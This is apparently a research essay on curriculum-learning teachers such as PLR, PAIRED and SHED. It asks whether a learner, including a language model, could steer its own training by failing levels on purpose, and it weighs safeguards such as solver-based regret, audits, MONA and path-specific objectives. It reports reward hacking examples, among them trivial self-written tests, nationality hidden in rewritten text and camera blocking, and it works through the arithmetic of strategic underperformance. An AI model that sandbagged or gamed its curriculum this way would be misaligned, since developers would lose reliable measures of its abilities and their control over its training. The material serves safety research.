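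Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Trainee to Trainer*, gave both jobs to one model, Qwen3-4B. The model learns to plan routes on a grid for several agents, which must reach their goals without colliding or falling into holes. A generator builds the puzzles from three settings for each of eight grid sizes: the share of puzzles with that size, the density of holes, and how often an agent has to wait for another. Training proceeds in rounds:

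1. The generator makes 4,000 puzzles with two agents, using random settings in the first round.
2. GRPO trains the model on these puzzles.
3. The trained model attempts a fixed validation set, and a program counts its errors by type and grid size.
4. The same model reads these counts, some general advice and a record of earlier settings and results, then writes new settings for the generator.
5. A program corrects any settings that break the rules, and the next round begins.

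After three rounds, Chen and colleagues tested the models on puzzles with more agents than in training. The table shows the percentage of valid solutions.

| Training | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Fixed random settings | 40.4 | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| Settings from the untrained model | 45.2 | 27.6 | 16.0 |
| Settings from the current model | 51.7 | 33.1 | 18.7 |
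| Settings from the current model, with full details of its training | 38.8 | 24.8 | 14.2 |

The current model chose better settings than the untrained one, although GRPO had rewarded it only for solving puzzles. On its first attempt, the untrained model assigned every puzzle to the four smallest grids. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve the puzzles also made the model better at diagnosing its weaknesses. The gap of 6.5 points on 1,200 three-agent test puzzles is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of puzzles, though repeated training runs might still differ. The comparisons do not include a conventional teacher such as prioritized level replay, so they do not show whether the model chooses better than a simple rule would.

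In this design, the model gets no credit for influencing the curriculum, either through its solutions or through the settings it writes. GRPO updates the weights only on puzzle solutions. Because the model uses the same weights to choose settings, these updates can also change its choices, but it receives no reward for choosing some settings over others.

The model can also influence its curriculum more easily than a learner in ordinary UED can. A maze student has to give up reward on one level to change the next, but this model can write down the settings directly. Chen and colleagues argue that the model cannot hack its reward, since it controls neither the reward function nor the validation set. But the settings alone still determine how easy the reward is to earn. On the three-agent test, the final model solved 69 per cent of the smallest grids and 32 per cent of the largest, so a model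 could earn more reward in training by choosing small grids.

The model gave the largest grids only 5 per cent of the puzzles in one round and 3 per cent in the next, when an equal split would have given them 12.5 per cent. Chen and colleagues interpret this as sensible teaching, because the largest grids were still too hard to provide much useful practice. The results support this interpretation. On the largest three-agent grids, the model solved 32 per cent of puzzles, compared with 19 per cent after training with fixed random settings. But a model avoiding hard work could have chosen the same settings, so the settings alone would not show why the model chose them.

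Other recent systems let the learner's results influence even more of its training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes Agent-World, which looks for gaps in an agent's abilities and creates tasks to fill them. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adapts the environment, the learner and the model that supplies rewards in one loop, so the standard for success can change along with the tasks.

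### What can a model do with knowledge of its training?

A language model could learn from a paper or a prompt how its behaviour affects later tasks, without trial and error. The record of earlier settings and results that Chen and colleagues supply also partly serves as a memory across rounds.

Chen and colleagues' experiments come closest to testing what a model does with such information. In the successful version, the prompt included the current round, the number of passes through the data in each round and the total planned. This was the only one of their six main versions in which the model consistently gave the largest grids a small share. Adding the training algorithm, the reward formula and the main technical settings to the prompt cut the three-agent result from 51.7 to 38.8 per cent, slightly below the result for fixed random settings. Chen and colleagues think these details distracted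 the model from the evidence about its failures. Qwen3-4B is small, and a more capable model might use the same details well.

So information about training can change the curriculum a model chooses, for better or worse. But the model was doing its assigned job, and the experiment was not designed to reveal a hidden aim. The model was told to analyse the progress of "an AI model", but not that this model was itself. Absolute Zero's prompt for writing program-reconstruction tasks similarly calls for a challenge that a "test subject" can still solve. Either model might have guessed that it was also the learner, but neither study tested this. A direct test would compare the settings a model chooses for itself with those it chooses for another model whose results are identical.

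Zhao and colleagues reported one worrying piece of reasoning from a Llama model trained with Absolute Zero. The model described its aim as "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment" and urged more work on oversight. The remark was not about the model's training or future tasks, so it is weak evidence about steering the curriculum.

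Other researchers have found that some language models can resist training by deliberately underperforming. This behaviour need not originate in the current training run, because a model may already have both its aims and its knowledge of reinforcement learning from earlier training. In that case, the model could steer its curriculum even if no outer loop had selected for steering.

Ordinary updates still discourage deliberate mistakes, but that pressure does not apply to the settings in Chen and colleagues' system. Whether a model in that system wrote settings to suit itself would depend mainly on the aims and habits it already had.

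## Can the teacher be made harder to influence?

A developer can limit a student's influence by scoring levels with information the student does not control, or by choosing some levels without regard to the student's results. Researchers have published several methods that do this, all intended to make students more robust or training more efficient. None of the papers tests its method against a student that steers its curriculum, so the case for each method as a safeguard rests on reasoning about how it works.

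### Scores with an outside reference

A solver can supply the half of regret that the student's own results cannot, namely the best possible return on a level. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, compared two estimates:

Solver-based estimate = best possible return − student's current average return

Record-based estimate = best return so far on this level − student's current average return

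The solver is a graph algorithm that computes a maze's best possible return from its layout. The solver-based and record-based estimates agree on a level that the student has played perfectly at least once. If the student has always failed a level whose best possible return is 1, the solver-based estimate is 1 and the record-based estimate is 0.

Under the record-based estimate, as under MaxMC, a student can therefore keep a level out of its curriculum by never solving it. With a solver, failing a level makes it more likely to return, and the student can remove it only by playing it well. The student can still make a level appear more often by failing it occasionally, as in the earlier three-level example. It gained less from steering there under exact regret than under positive value loss.

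Abdel Sadek and colleagues built the solver to study goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that coincides with the intended one only during training. In one of their mazes, a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner, so it may learn to go to the corner instead. Domain randomisation prevented this only when the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of training levels. Regret-based teachers find and repeat the levels where the cheese is elsewhere, because a mouse that heads for the corner has high regret on them. ACCEL with the solver-based estimate taught the intended goal in all three of their environments, even when only one random level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals.

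The record-based estimate failed in an environment where the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. A few have 10 keys and 3 chests, where collecting every key wastes time. Because the mouse seldom earned a high return on these rare levels by chance, its record stayed low and the estimate understated its regret. ACCEL then did worse than domain randomisation. A student that deliberately held back on those levels would leave the same low record, though nothing suggests that the mouse was steering its curriculum.

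The main drawback is that a developer has to write a solver for each environment. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), exact regret is generally intractable because the best policy for each level is unknown. FARR, which Lanier and colleagues published in 2022, gets around this by training a separate policy on every level it scores. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this takes so much simulation that a developer must trade the accuracy of the regret estimates against the number of levels. A solver that sees the whole maze may also set a standard that a student with a partial view cannot meet. The teacher can then keep choosing levels where regret cannot fall, as happened when Beukman and colleagues gave PLR exact regret.

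PAIRED uses its antagonist as the reference, so it needs no solver, but it has performed poorly in practice. In the car-racing experiments of Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, PAIRED students averaged a return of 19 on tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits, compared with 341 for domain randomisation. The variant REPAIRED, which gives each student its own replay buffer and trains both only on replayed levels, reached 293. The antagonist also shares the protagonist's curriculum. A reference student trained only on random levels would be more independent, but it might fail on the rare, hard levels where a reference matters most.

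A student can influence a separate judge even if it never affects the judge's training. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes a case from distillation, in which a student language model writes text and learns to match a teacher model's predictions for each next word. The teacher bases these predictions on what the student has written so far, so if the student starts repeating itself, the teacher predicts more repetition and the two appear to agree. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions cut the measured disagreement by a factor of 63, although the text had become worthless. A student can't influence a maze solver this way if the solver reads only the maze's layout.

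### A fixed share of random levels

The simplest way to limit the student's influence is to draw some training levels from a source that does not depend on the student's behaviour. If a fifth of training uses random levels, a kind of level that makes up 10 per cent of random draws will make up at least 2 per cent of training, whatever the student does. This protection is weak for rare kinds of level. If one random layout in a thousand forces the student to fetch a key, the same fifth guarantees only one such layout in every 5,000 training levels.

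*Grounded Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated robot to drive through cluttered spaces. Each task had a set probability of coming from a collection meant to represent the real world, and a trained teacher generated the rest. The full method succeeded on 81.85 per cent of test tasks. Without the tasks from the collection, success fell to 76.36 per cent, about the same as training with no curriculum. Results varied by several points between the three training runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

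The design was meant to keep training relevant to the real world. In one respect, it gives the robot more influence than PAIRED does. The teacher receives the robot's latest result before generating the next task, so a single failure can immediately change that task. However, the generator learned what tasks look like from the real-world collection, which should limit how far the robot's behaviour can change the curriculum.

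### Robust PLR removes the random share

The original version of prioritized level replay had a random share built in, because the student trained on new random levels as well as replayed ones. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues showed that this weakens its claim to minimise regret. They model training as a game between a student and two teachers. With probability p, a teacher that maximises regret picks the level, and otherwise a second teacher picks one at random. If returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, then at equilibrium the student's largest regret exceeds the smallest achievable value by at most

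2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

The gap arises because the student maximises its average return over the whole mixture. It may do worse on high-regret levels if that lets it do better on random ones, and it can gain less this way when random levels make up a smaller share of the mixture. The bound reflects a gap that can actually occur. In one environment that Jiang, Dennis and colleagues constructed, a student that trains on random levels half the time can settle on a policy whose largest regret is nearly 0.75, when 0.5 was possible.

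Their remedy, robust PLR, sets the share of training on random levels to zero. The student still plays new levels, but the algorithm uses those episodes only to score the levels, and it updates the student's network only on replayed levels. The bound is then zero, so the student plays a minimax regret policy at equilibrium if the scores equal true regret.

Robust PLR also generalised better in tests. On the Formula 1 tracks it averaged 534, compared with 408 for ordinary PLR, even though it made half as many updates. In mazes, its average test return was 0.6, compared with 0.5 for ordinary PLR after the same amount of play, and 0.7 once it had made as many updates. Jiang notes that ACCEL also trains only on replayed levels.

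The change makes it easier for the student to steer the teacher, because the student now trains only on levels that its own results helped to select. The table shows the trade-off when returns lie between 0 and 1. The last column gives the minimum share of training for a kind of level that makes up 10 per cent of random draws, if the student's results keep that kind out of replay altogether.

| Random share of training | Bound on extra regret | Guaranteed share for that kind of level |
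|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5% |
| 20% | 0.4 | 2% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 0% (robust PLR) | 0 | 0% |

With a random share of 50 per cent, which matches the replay rate in these experiments, the bound is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1. A share of 5 per cent would keep most of the guarantee and a little of the protection. But the guarantee assumes that the teacher can measure true regret. When the scores come from the student's own results, a student that always fails a level can have high regret but a score of 0, and robust PLR will never train it on that level.

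Robust PLR also removes a penalty for deliberately failing new levels. In ordinary PLR, the student trains on the same episode used to score a new level, so the update discourages deliberate failure. Robust PLR doesn't train the student on that episode, so nothing discourages failure until the level is replayed, and a low enough score prevents replay. This matters only if the student can tell new levels from replayed ones, which would require remembering earlier levels.

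### Going back to old levels

PLR has another source of levels that does not depend on their scores. Some replays go to levels that have waited a long time, a rule that Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel call staleness-aware prioritisation. If P_S(i) is the probability that the ranking gives level i, its overall chance of replay is

P(i) = (1 − ρ) P_S(i) + ρ (c − C_i) / Σ_j (c − C_j)

Here c is the number of episodes so far, C_i is the episode in which the student last played level i, and ρ is the staleness share. The rule exists because each level's score is updated only when the student plays that level, and old scores become misleading as the student changes.

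Sampling partly by staleness multiplies the effect of a change in rank by 1 − ρ. In the earlier buffer of four levels, with ρ at 0.3 and equal waiting times, each level gets 7.5 per cent from staleness plus 70 per cent of the share it had without staleness. A fall from first rank to last therefore lowers a level's share by 25 percentage points (from 41 to 16 per cent) instead of 36. At the sharper temperature of the original Procgen experiments, the same fall would take the share from 77 to 7.5 per cent, whereas without staleness it would drop almost to zero.

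The more useful effect is that no level in the buffer permanently disappears from training. A student that fails a level to avoid it will meet that level again, and each replay is a training episode that discourages failure. Replay also helps correct accidental habits of failing that persist because the student doesn't get enough practice. It can't help if the student never succeeds on a level, even by chance, because the update then has no success to reinforce.

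Staleness has less effect in large buffers. In a buffer of K levels, a level replayed only because of staleness comes up about once every K/ρ replays. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues used 4,000 levels and a ρ of 0.3 in their mazes, so such a level would come up about once every 13,000 replays. Staleness also does little to stop a student from getting a favourite level replayed often, because the ranking still decides 70 per cent of replays.

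It also does not protect a level that leaves the buffer. When the buffer is full and a new level arrives, the algorithm finds the stored level with the lowest overall chance of replay and replaces it if the new one has a higher score. Suppose the student fails a level and the failure reduces the level's score to 0. The level then ranks last by score, and its staleness is also 0 because the student has just played it. It therefore has the lowest chance of replay, and the next new level with a positive score will replace it. A fixed set of training levels, such as the 200 in the Procgen experiments, avoids this problem because the teacher never has to drop any.

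Sampling levels by staleness makes the student practise on some levels with low scores, but a certain amount of it seems to help overall. On Procgen, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel found that PLR beat uniform sampling only when it used both scores and staleness. The best staleness share was 10 per cent there and 30 per cent in grid mazes. In car racing, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues set the share to 70 per cent. These settings gave good results on test levels for students that were not trying to avoid anything. The best share for a student that tries to steer its curriculum could be higher.

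### Why correcting hidden facts is a different problem

A curriculum can mislead a student about how often things happen. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) give the example of a car that learns to drive on roads with patches of invisible ice. A teacher that looks for difficult levels may choose icy roads far more often than they occur. The student can't see the ice, so it learns to expect ice everywhere and drives too slowly in good weather. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues call this curriculum-induced covariate shift.

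In a smaller experiment, the student crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and the student cannot see which. The apple is correct 70 per cent of the time and gives a reward of 3, while the banana is correct 30 per cent of the time and gives a reward of 10. Always choosing the banana is best, since its average reward is 3.0, compared with 2.1 for the apple. But a teacher that maximises regret keeps switching the correct fruit to whichever one the student has stopped choosing. Robust PLR did worse than domain randomisation in this experiment.

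One solution is to stop the teacher from controlling the hidden fact. In the fruit task, the teacher still chooses the rooms, but chance decides which fruit is correct, at the true rate. This worked well there. As a side effect, it removes some of the student's influence, because the student can't change which fruit is correct. In the driving task, though, it would leave the student with little practice on ice.

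Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR) lets the teacher choose the icy roads but changes what the student learns from them. At each step:

1. The student observes the real level and chooses an action.
2. The algorithm works out how likely each possible pattern of ice is, given everything the student has observed and the true frequency of ice.
3. It draws one pattern from these probabilities and places a second simulator in the same physical state, but with that ice.
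4. It applies the student's action in the second simulator, and the student learns from the reward and next state that result.

So the student visits situations that icy roads produce, such as a skid, but learns to act in them as if ice were as common as it really is. Jiang and colleagues proved that at equilibrium the student's policy is close to optimal for the true frequencies, even in situations that rarely arise. The method requires knowledge of the true frequencies and a simulator that can restart from any state.

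The table gives average returns on the Formula 1 tracks over ten training runs. Under usual conditions, about 6 per cent of the track is icy.

| Ice on the test track | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Robust PLR with ice left to chance | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual conditions | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

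Robust PLR gave its student less ice than domain randomisation did. Jiang and colleagues suggest that estimated regret was higher on clear tracks because returns are higher there.

SAMPLR corrects what the student learns from a level, whereas steering affects which levels the student gets. Either problem can occur without the other. A fixed timetable that began with icy roads would bias the student's expectations even though the student had no influence on it. In a maze that the student can see in full, there are no beliefs about hidden facts to correct, but the student's results can still determine which mazes come next. If a student failed on icy roads until the teacher stopped choosing them, SAMPLR would not bring them back. Its analysis assumes that every setting has some chance of appearing in the curriculum, and a steering student might prevent that.

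### Checking what the curriculum has dropped

A developer could look for signs of influence afterwards instead of limiting it in advance. A level takes little space to store, often just a random seed, so the system could log every level that leaves the buffer, along with the student's results. It could then periodically test the current student on a random sample of these levels, without updating the scores or the student's weights. Most dropped levels should be ones the student has mastered or has never solved. Levels that it used to solve but now fails are worth investigating.

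The sample does not need to be large. If 1 per cent of the dropped levels were of this kind, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The same check could cover levels still in the buffer. In the example with three levels and exact regret, the student failed an easy level 31 per cent of the time to keep it in the curriculum. Ten attempts would have about a 98 per cent chance of revealing at least one failure, if the student behaved the same way during the audit.

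The developer can check whether the student has stopped showing a skill by running earlier saved copies of the student on the same levels. If an old copy solves a level that the current student fails, the student has either forgotten how or is withholding the skill. This doesn't work for levels that the student has failed from the start, where the developer would need a solver or a separately trained student instead.

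The nearest existing system is SHED, from Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*. Its teacher tests the student on a fixed set of levels, generates a new level, trains the student on it for a while and tests again. The system keeps the test levels out of training. If p_i and p_i′ are the student's results on test level i before and after, the teacher earns

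Σ_i (p_i′ − p_i) − η × cv

where cv, the coefficient of variation, measures how unevenly the changes are spread, and η sets the weight of that penalty. Li and colleagues added the penalty to promote balanced progress, but it would also make a useful alarm. If a student improves by 0.04 on each of ten levels, the total gain is 0.4 and cv is 0. If it improves by 0.1 on nine levels and loses 0.5 on the tenth, the total is the same, but cv is about 4.7. Ordinary forgetting would set off the alarm too.

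SHED was designed to train students with few levels. Its teacher acts on the student's test results, which gives the student another way to influence the curriculum. Leaving aside the penalty and any discounting, the gains in those results over a run add up to the final result minus the first, so the student cannot inflate the total by doing badly and then recovering. But it can change which levels get credit for the gains. If it did badly on the tests that followed hard levels and recovered on those that followed easy ones, the teacher would learn that easy levels teach more. The student does not train on the test episodes, so ordinary updates would not discourage these failures. An audit avoids this problem only if its results go to the developer, not the teacher.

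## Can the student be trained so that steering does not pay?

Changes to the teacher limit how a student can influence its curriculum. A developer can also change what the student gains from that influence, by choosing which consequences of its behaviour count in training. The developer can stop assigning credit across levels, compare learners in any outer loop on levels that none of them has influenced, train the student on regret instead of return, or exclude from training any return that reaches the student through the teacher's score. UED researchers have used the first three methods, but to improve performance. Nobody appears to have tried the fourth with a UED teacher, or to have tested any of the four on a student that steers.

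### Ending credit with the level

PLR and PAIRED students normally get credit only for rewards within the same level. The prediction error is r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), and the code sets V(s_{t+1}) to zero at the last step of a level because there is no next state. If a bug made the code use the first state of the next level as s_{t+1}, the student would also get credit for whichever level followed. Suppose the value function predicts 0.9 at the start of an easy level and 0.2 at the start of a hard one. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Dennis and colleagues used for PAIRED, the last action in a level would get about 0.7 more credit when an easy level came next. Training would then reinforce behaviour that made easy levels more likely.

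The PAIRED students also have a recurrent network, whose memory carries information from one step to the next. Clearing this memory between levels keeps a student from noticing how the teacher reacts, but it does not erase the fixed habits stored in the weights.

Clearing the student's memory too often limits what it can learn. AdA, the agent in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, could not learn across trials if its developers wiped its memory after each one. Developers need to cut off credit and memory only where the teacher can react, which for AdA is between tasks.

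Some teachers can act during an episode. In one experiment, Dennis and colleagues had the generator apply forces to a simulated hopping robot's joints at every step. The generator's only input was the time step, so the robot could not change the forces by moving differently. A generator that also received the robot's movements as input could react to them during the episode, and the robot could then be rewarded for steering it even if credit stopped when the episode ended.

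### What happens when the horizon is shorter still

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a much shorter horizon on a related problem, multi-step reward hacking. In reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. The multi-step kind needs at least two steps that achieve nothing separately. Deliberate underperformance has this structure, because failing a level benefits the student only if it later does well on the levels it gets as a result.

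Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an action on the rewards that follow it. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains an action a in state s only on

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what actually happens. The agent can therefore learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful. Farquhar and colleagues proved that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, although it still has one to impress the overseer now.

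They compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods within each setting. In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The model was rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for writing thorough ones. Under ordinary training it learned to write trivial tests, so its measured reward was high but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better. The result held over ten runs of each method, though the researchers had prompted the model to program badly at first so that training could improve it.

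In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that the right answer matched the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time and nationality every time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. Its decisions were better than is possible without using nationality, and they got much worse when the researchers swapped the nationality labels. The model trained with MONA did about as well as is possible without nationality, and swapping the labels made no difference.

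The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original release. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 per cent of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent.

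The loan task is the closest to a curriculum, because its first step affects a record that the second step depends on, much as a student's failure affects a score. But none of the settings had a teacher that chose levels, and two were only two steps long.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version with a horizon longer than one step. It counts rewards from the next M steps in full and ignores all later ones, whereas discounting leaves some weight on every later reward. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons made hacking more likely, but they also helped the agent finish the task when the overseer's estimates were noisy. With a window of several steps, rewards outside the window can still influence an action indirectly. For example, a reward at step 5 may be outside the window for step 1 but inside the window for step 3. It then changes what the agent learns to do at step 3, and so what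 an action at step 1 leads to.

The protection also depends on where the approval comes from. When the researchers based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model finished the loan task, the hidden encoding of nationality returned. A UED developer would restore credit for steering in the same way by giving students a bonus for how useful their next levels were, as measured on the levels the teacher actually chose.

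MONA lowers performance, because an agent trained on less of its reward will almost by definition collect less of it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which an overseer would probably not have approved. Experts thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems.

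The drawback should be smaller for a student whose horizon is one level, because each maze has its own reward and the student can learn to solve it without an overseer. But the developer can no longer teach the student to seek out good practice, since the student would get no credit for behavior that brought it useful levels.

When an overseer is needed, its quality matters a great deal. Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with classifiers trained on examples. In the best version, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of episodes. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it had hardly learned to do anything. The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

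### Comparing learners on levels they did not influence

Using a short horizon in the student's own update does not stop an outer loop from selecting students that steer their curriculum. Krueger and colleagues' learners gave no weight to future rewards, but many still learned to sacrifice present reward when population-based training selected among them. The remedy is to compare all learners on the same levels, chosen independently of their behavior.

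In the earlier example, the student that failed easy levels to avoid hard ones nearly always won when the two students were compared on their own curricula. If each student instead plays 50 easy and 50 hard levels, the student that always solves easy levels wins all but about one in 10,000 comparisons.

Researchers who train with many different settings and keep the best run are also acting as an outer loop that selects among learners. The measure they use matters in the same way. Dennis and colleagues did this twice. For their experiments on complexity, they chose the settings whose students solved the longest paths in the last fifth of training. That measure depends on which mazes the generator built, which in turn depends on the students' earlier results. For their tests on unfamiliar mazes, they chose from a shortlist of settings using results on separate validation mazes.

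The first measure favoured students that learned from ordinary return, and the second favoured students that learned from regret. Other settings differed too, so the payoff may not explain this, but the choice of measure clearly affected which students the researchers kept. The shortlist was also less independent than the final choice, because it contained the settings with the highest generator reward, which rises when the protagonist does badly and the antagonist does well. A final test on fixed levels cannot recover a good student that an earlier filter removed.

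The XLand system in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* is the closest large-scale example, because its population-based training compared agents on validation tasks. After each generation, the system added new agents to the validation set as co-players and used them to update its estimate of the best obtainable score. A strong agent therefore raised the standard for its successors. But the standard stayed the same within a generation, so an agent could not improve its own position by holding back. The final test set used the same seven co-players throughout.

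Repeated selection on one set of levels will gradually favour learners that happen to suit those levels, so a developer would need to replace the set now and then. The replacements must come from a source that does not depend on the learners' results, which rules out a replay buffer. Even then, selection could favour learners that fail in training when failing brings them better practice.

### Regret as the student's payoff

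If regret is measured exactly, a student that is penalized for every point of regret gains nothing by misleading a teacher that maximizes regret. Dennis and colleagues used this penalty in their original algorithm, where the protagonist's reward is minus the estimated regret.

Training an ordinary student to minimise regret instead of maximising return makes little difference. The best possible return on a level is a constant, so subtracting it does not change which actions are better there. This is also why Jiang and colleagues could prove that robust PLR leads to a minimax regret policy at equilibrium, although the student in their model maximises return. At an equilibrium, each player takes the other's choice as given. The choice between regret and return matters only if the student gets credit for the teacher's reaction, whether through planning, an outer loop or a return that continues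 across levels.

Even then, it works only with the right teacher. Suppose a perfect player would earn 1 on both the easy and hard levels from before. The student solves the easy level with probability q and the hard one 20 per cent of the time. One teacher gives the hard level with probability q, as before, and the other always gives the level with the highest regret.

| q | Average return, first teacher | Minus regret, first teacher | Minus regret, regret-maximising teacher |
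|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.64 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

With the first teacher, the student still does best by failing 40 per cent of the easy levels, because regret here is 1 minus return and changing the payoff makes no difference. With the regret-maximising teacher, the student gains nothing by failing easy levels, because it gets the hard level either way. PLR's usual scores do not measure exact regret, and its rank rule does not always choose the top level, so a regret payoff would protect a PLR student much less than this teacher does.

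In PAIRED, rewarding the antagonist for regret also removes its incentive to fail hard levels on purpose. In the original algorithm, the antagonist's reward is the estimated regret, so higher estimated regret benefits both it and the generator. In the earlier three-level example, the antagonist's reward would fall from 0.3 on the hard level to 0 on the mastered ones.

In practice, PAIRED does not use exact regret. Subtracting the other student's best return at the end of an episode could make the reward for reaching the goal negative. Dennis and colleagues therefore subtract 1/T of that return at each step, where T is the time limit, so a student that reaches the goal early receives only part of the penalty.

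Suppose both students solve one maze in 10% of the time limit and another in 80%. The protagonist's regret relative to the antagonist is 0 on both, but its reward, ignoring discounting, is 0.91 − 0.1 × 0.91 ≈ 0.82 on the short maze and 0.28 − 0.8 × 0.28 ≈ 0.06 on the long one. An outer loop that selected students by this reward would still favour those that got short mazes.

The payoff is also noisy, since it depends on how well another student happened to play. Dennis and colleagues suspected that this noise was why students learned more complex behaviour from ordinary return. Outside PAIRED, estimates of regret usually come from the student's own results, so the payoff could reward the failures it was meant to prevent. A developer would need a solver or a reference student before using regret as a safeguard.

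### Cutting the route through the teacher's score

A student's behaviour on a level affects its total return by two routes:

behaviour → return on this level

behaviour → score → next levels → later return

Steering uses only the second. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes how to train an agent on some routes and not others. The method starts from a causal influence diagram, where arrows run from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action through that thing to its reward.

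Their method protects what they call delicate state, a part of the environment that an agent could easily manipulate and for which a designer cannot simply write a good reward. One of their examples is a measure of the agent's performance that another agent uses, which fairly describes a teacher's score.

Let a be the student's behaviour, ā some default behaviour, and Z the teacher's state, including its scores. Write Z_a for the state that follows from a. Then the two objectives are

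Ordinary objective: U(a, Z_a)

Path-specific objective: U(a, Z_ā)

The second evaluates the student's actual play as if the teacher had responded to the default. This changes only how credit is calculated, so the real teacher can keep using the real scores.

Suppose the default student would get the hard level 60 per cent of the time. In the two-level example, a student that masters the easy level then scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.52, and one that fails it 40 per cent of the time scores 0.36. Under the ordinary objective, the student that mastered the easy level scored only 0.20, while the other scored 0.36. The choice of default matters because if the default student never got the easy level, both students would score 0.20 and the objective would not reward mastery.

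Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to estimate Z_ā, and each has a counterpart in PLR:

- A trusted policy supplies the default behaviour. An old saved copy of the student could play the levels, and a second copy of the teacher could score its results.
- A rule predicts how the state would normally develop. This could be a typical schedule of levels from earlier training runs.
- The state stays frozen. The developer could save the scores at one moment and evaluate every learner on levels drawn from them.

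The frozen version is close to selection on a fixed set of levels. It would stop working if the developer kept refreshing the saved scores from each learner's own buffer, because earlier failures would then benefit the learner again.

In the paper's small test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. An agent whose objective treats the person as still on the path takes the long way and gets 1. When a tenth of this agent's actions were random, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then used the short path, so it averaged 1.43. Similarly, a student with a path-specific objective should not fail a level to get an easier one, but should play the easier one well if an accidental failure produced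 it.

The larger test used Krueger and colleagues' news recommenders, with readers' interests as the delicate state. Population-based training scored each recommender as if it had not changed those interests. Over 100 runs, all three kinds of default slowed the drift in interests, with similar accuracy and less than 15 per cent more training time. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but increased it later. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that a swapped learner eventually returns to an environment it has influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive to steer without removing it.

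The main difficulty is usually working out what would have happened under the default. Experiments alone cannot identify this for effects more than one step ahead, though a simulator can. UED has simulators for its levels, but a different curriculum would also have taught the student different skills. A full comparison would therefore require training a second student, and frozen scores approximate it with less compute.

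The diagrams are also limited as evidence. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which uses them to study human override of AI systems, notes that an arrow shows only that an incentive is possible, not that a particular policy has it or exploits it. For example, the second route above exists in every UED system in which the student's results affect its levels, including those where ordinary training gives that route no weight.

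Removing the incentive also does not stop the influence. In the news simulation, readers' interests drifted even when the recommendations were random, because readers came to like whatever they saw. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a state stable if side effects on it are unlikely to do harm, and their method is safe only for stable states. Curricula are often not stable in this sense. The weak driver in Mediratta and colleagues' car-racing experiment kept the tracks simple without being rewarded for it, so a path-specific objective would not have fixed that failure. Krueger and colleagues similarly note that a learner can lack an incentive to change something without having an incentive to preserve it.

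### A student that steers without being paid

All four methods control what training reinforces, so they do less about aims the student already has. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this about MONA. If developers succeed in giving a model a character, the model may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. A language model could also begin a curriculum with a preference about its own training.

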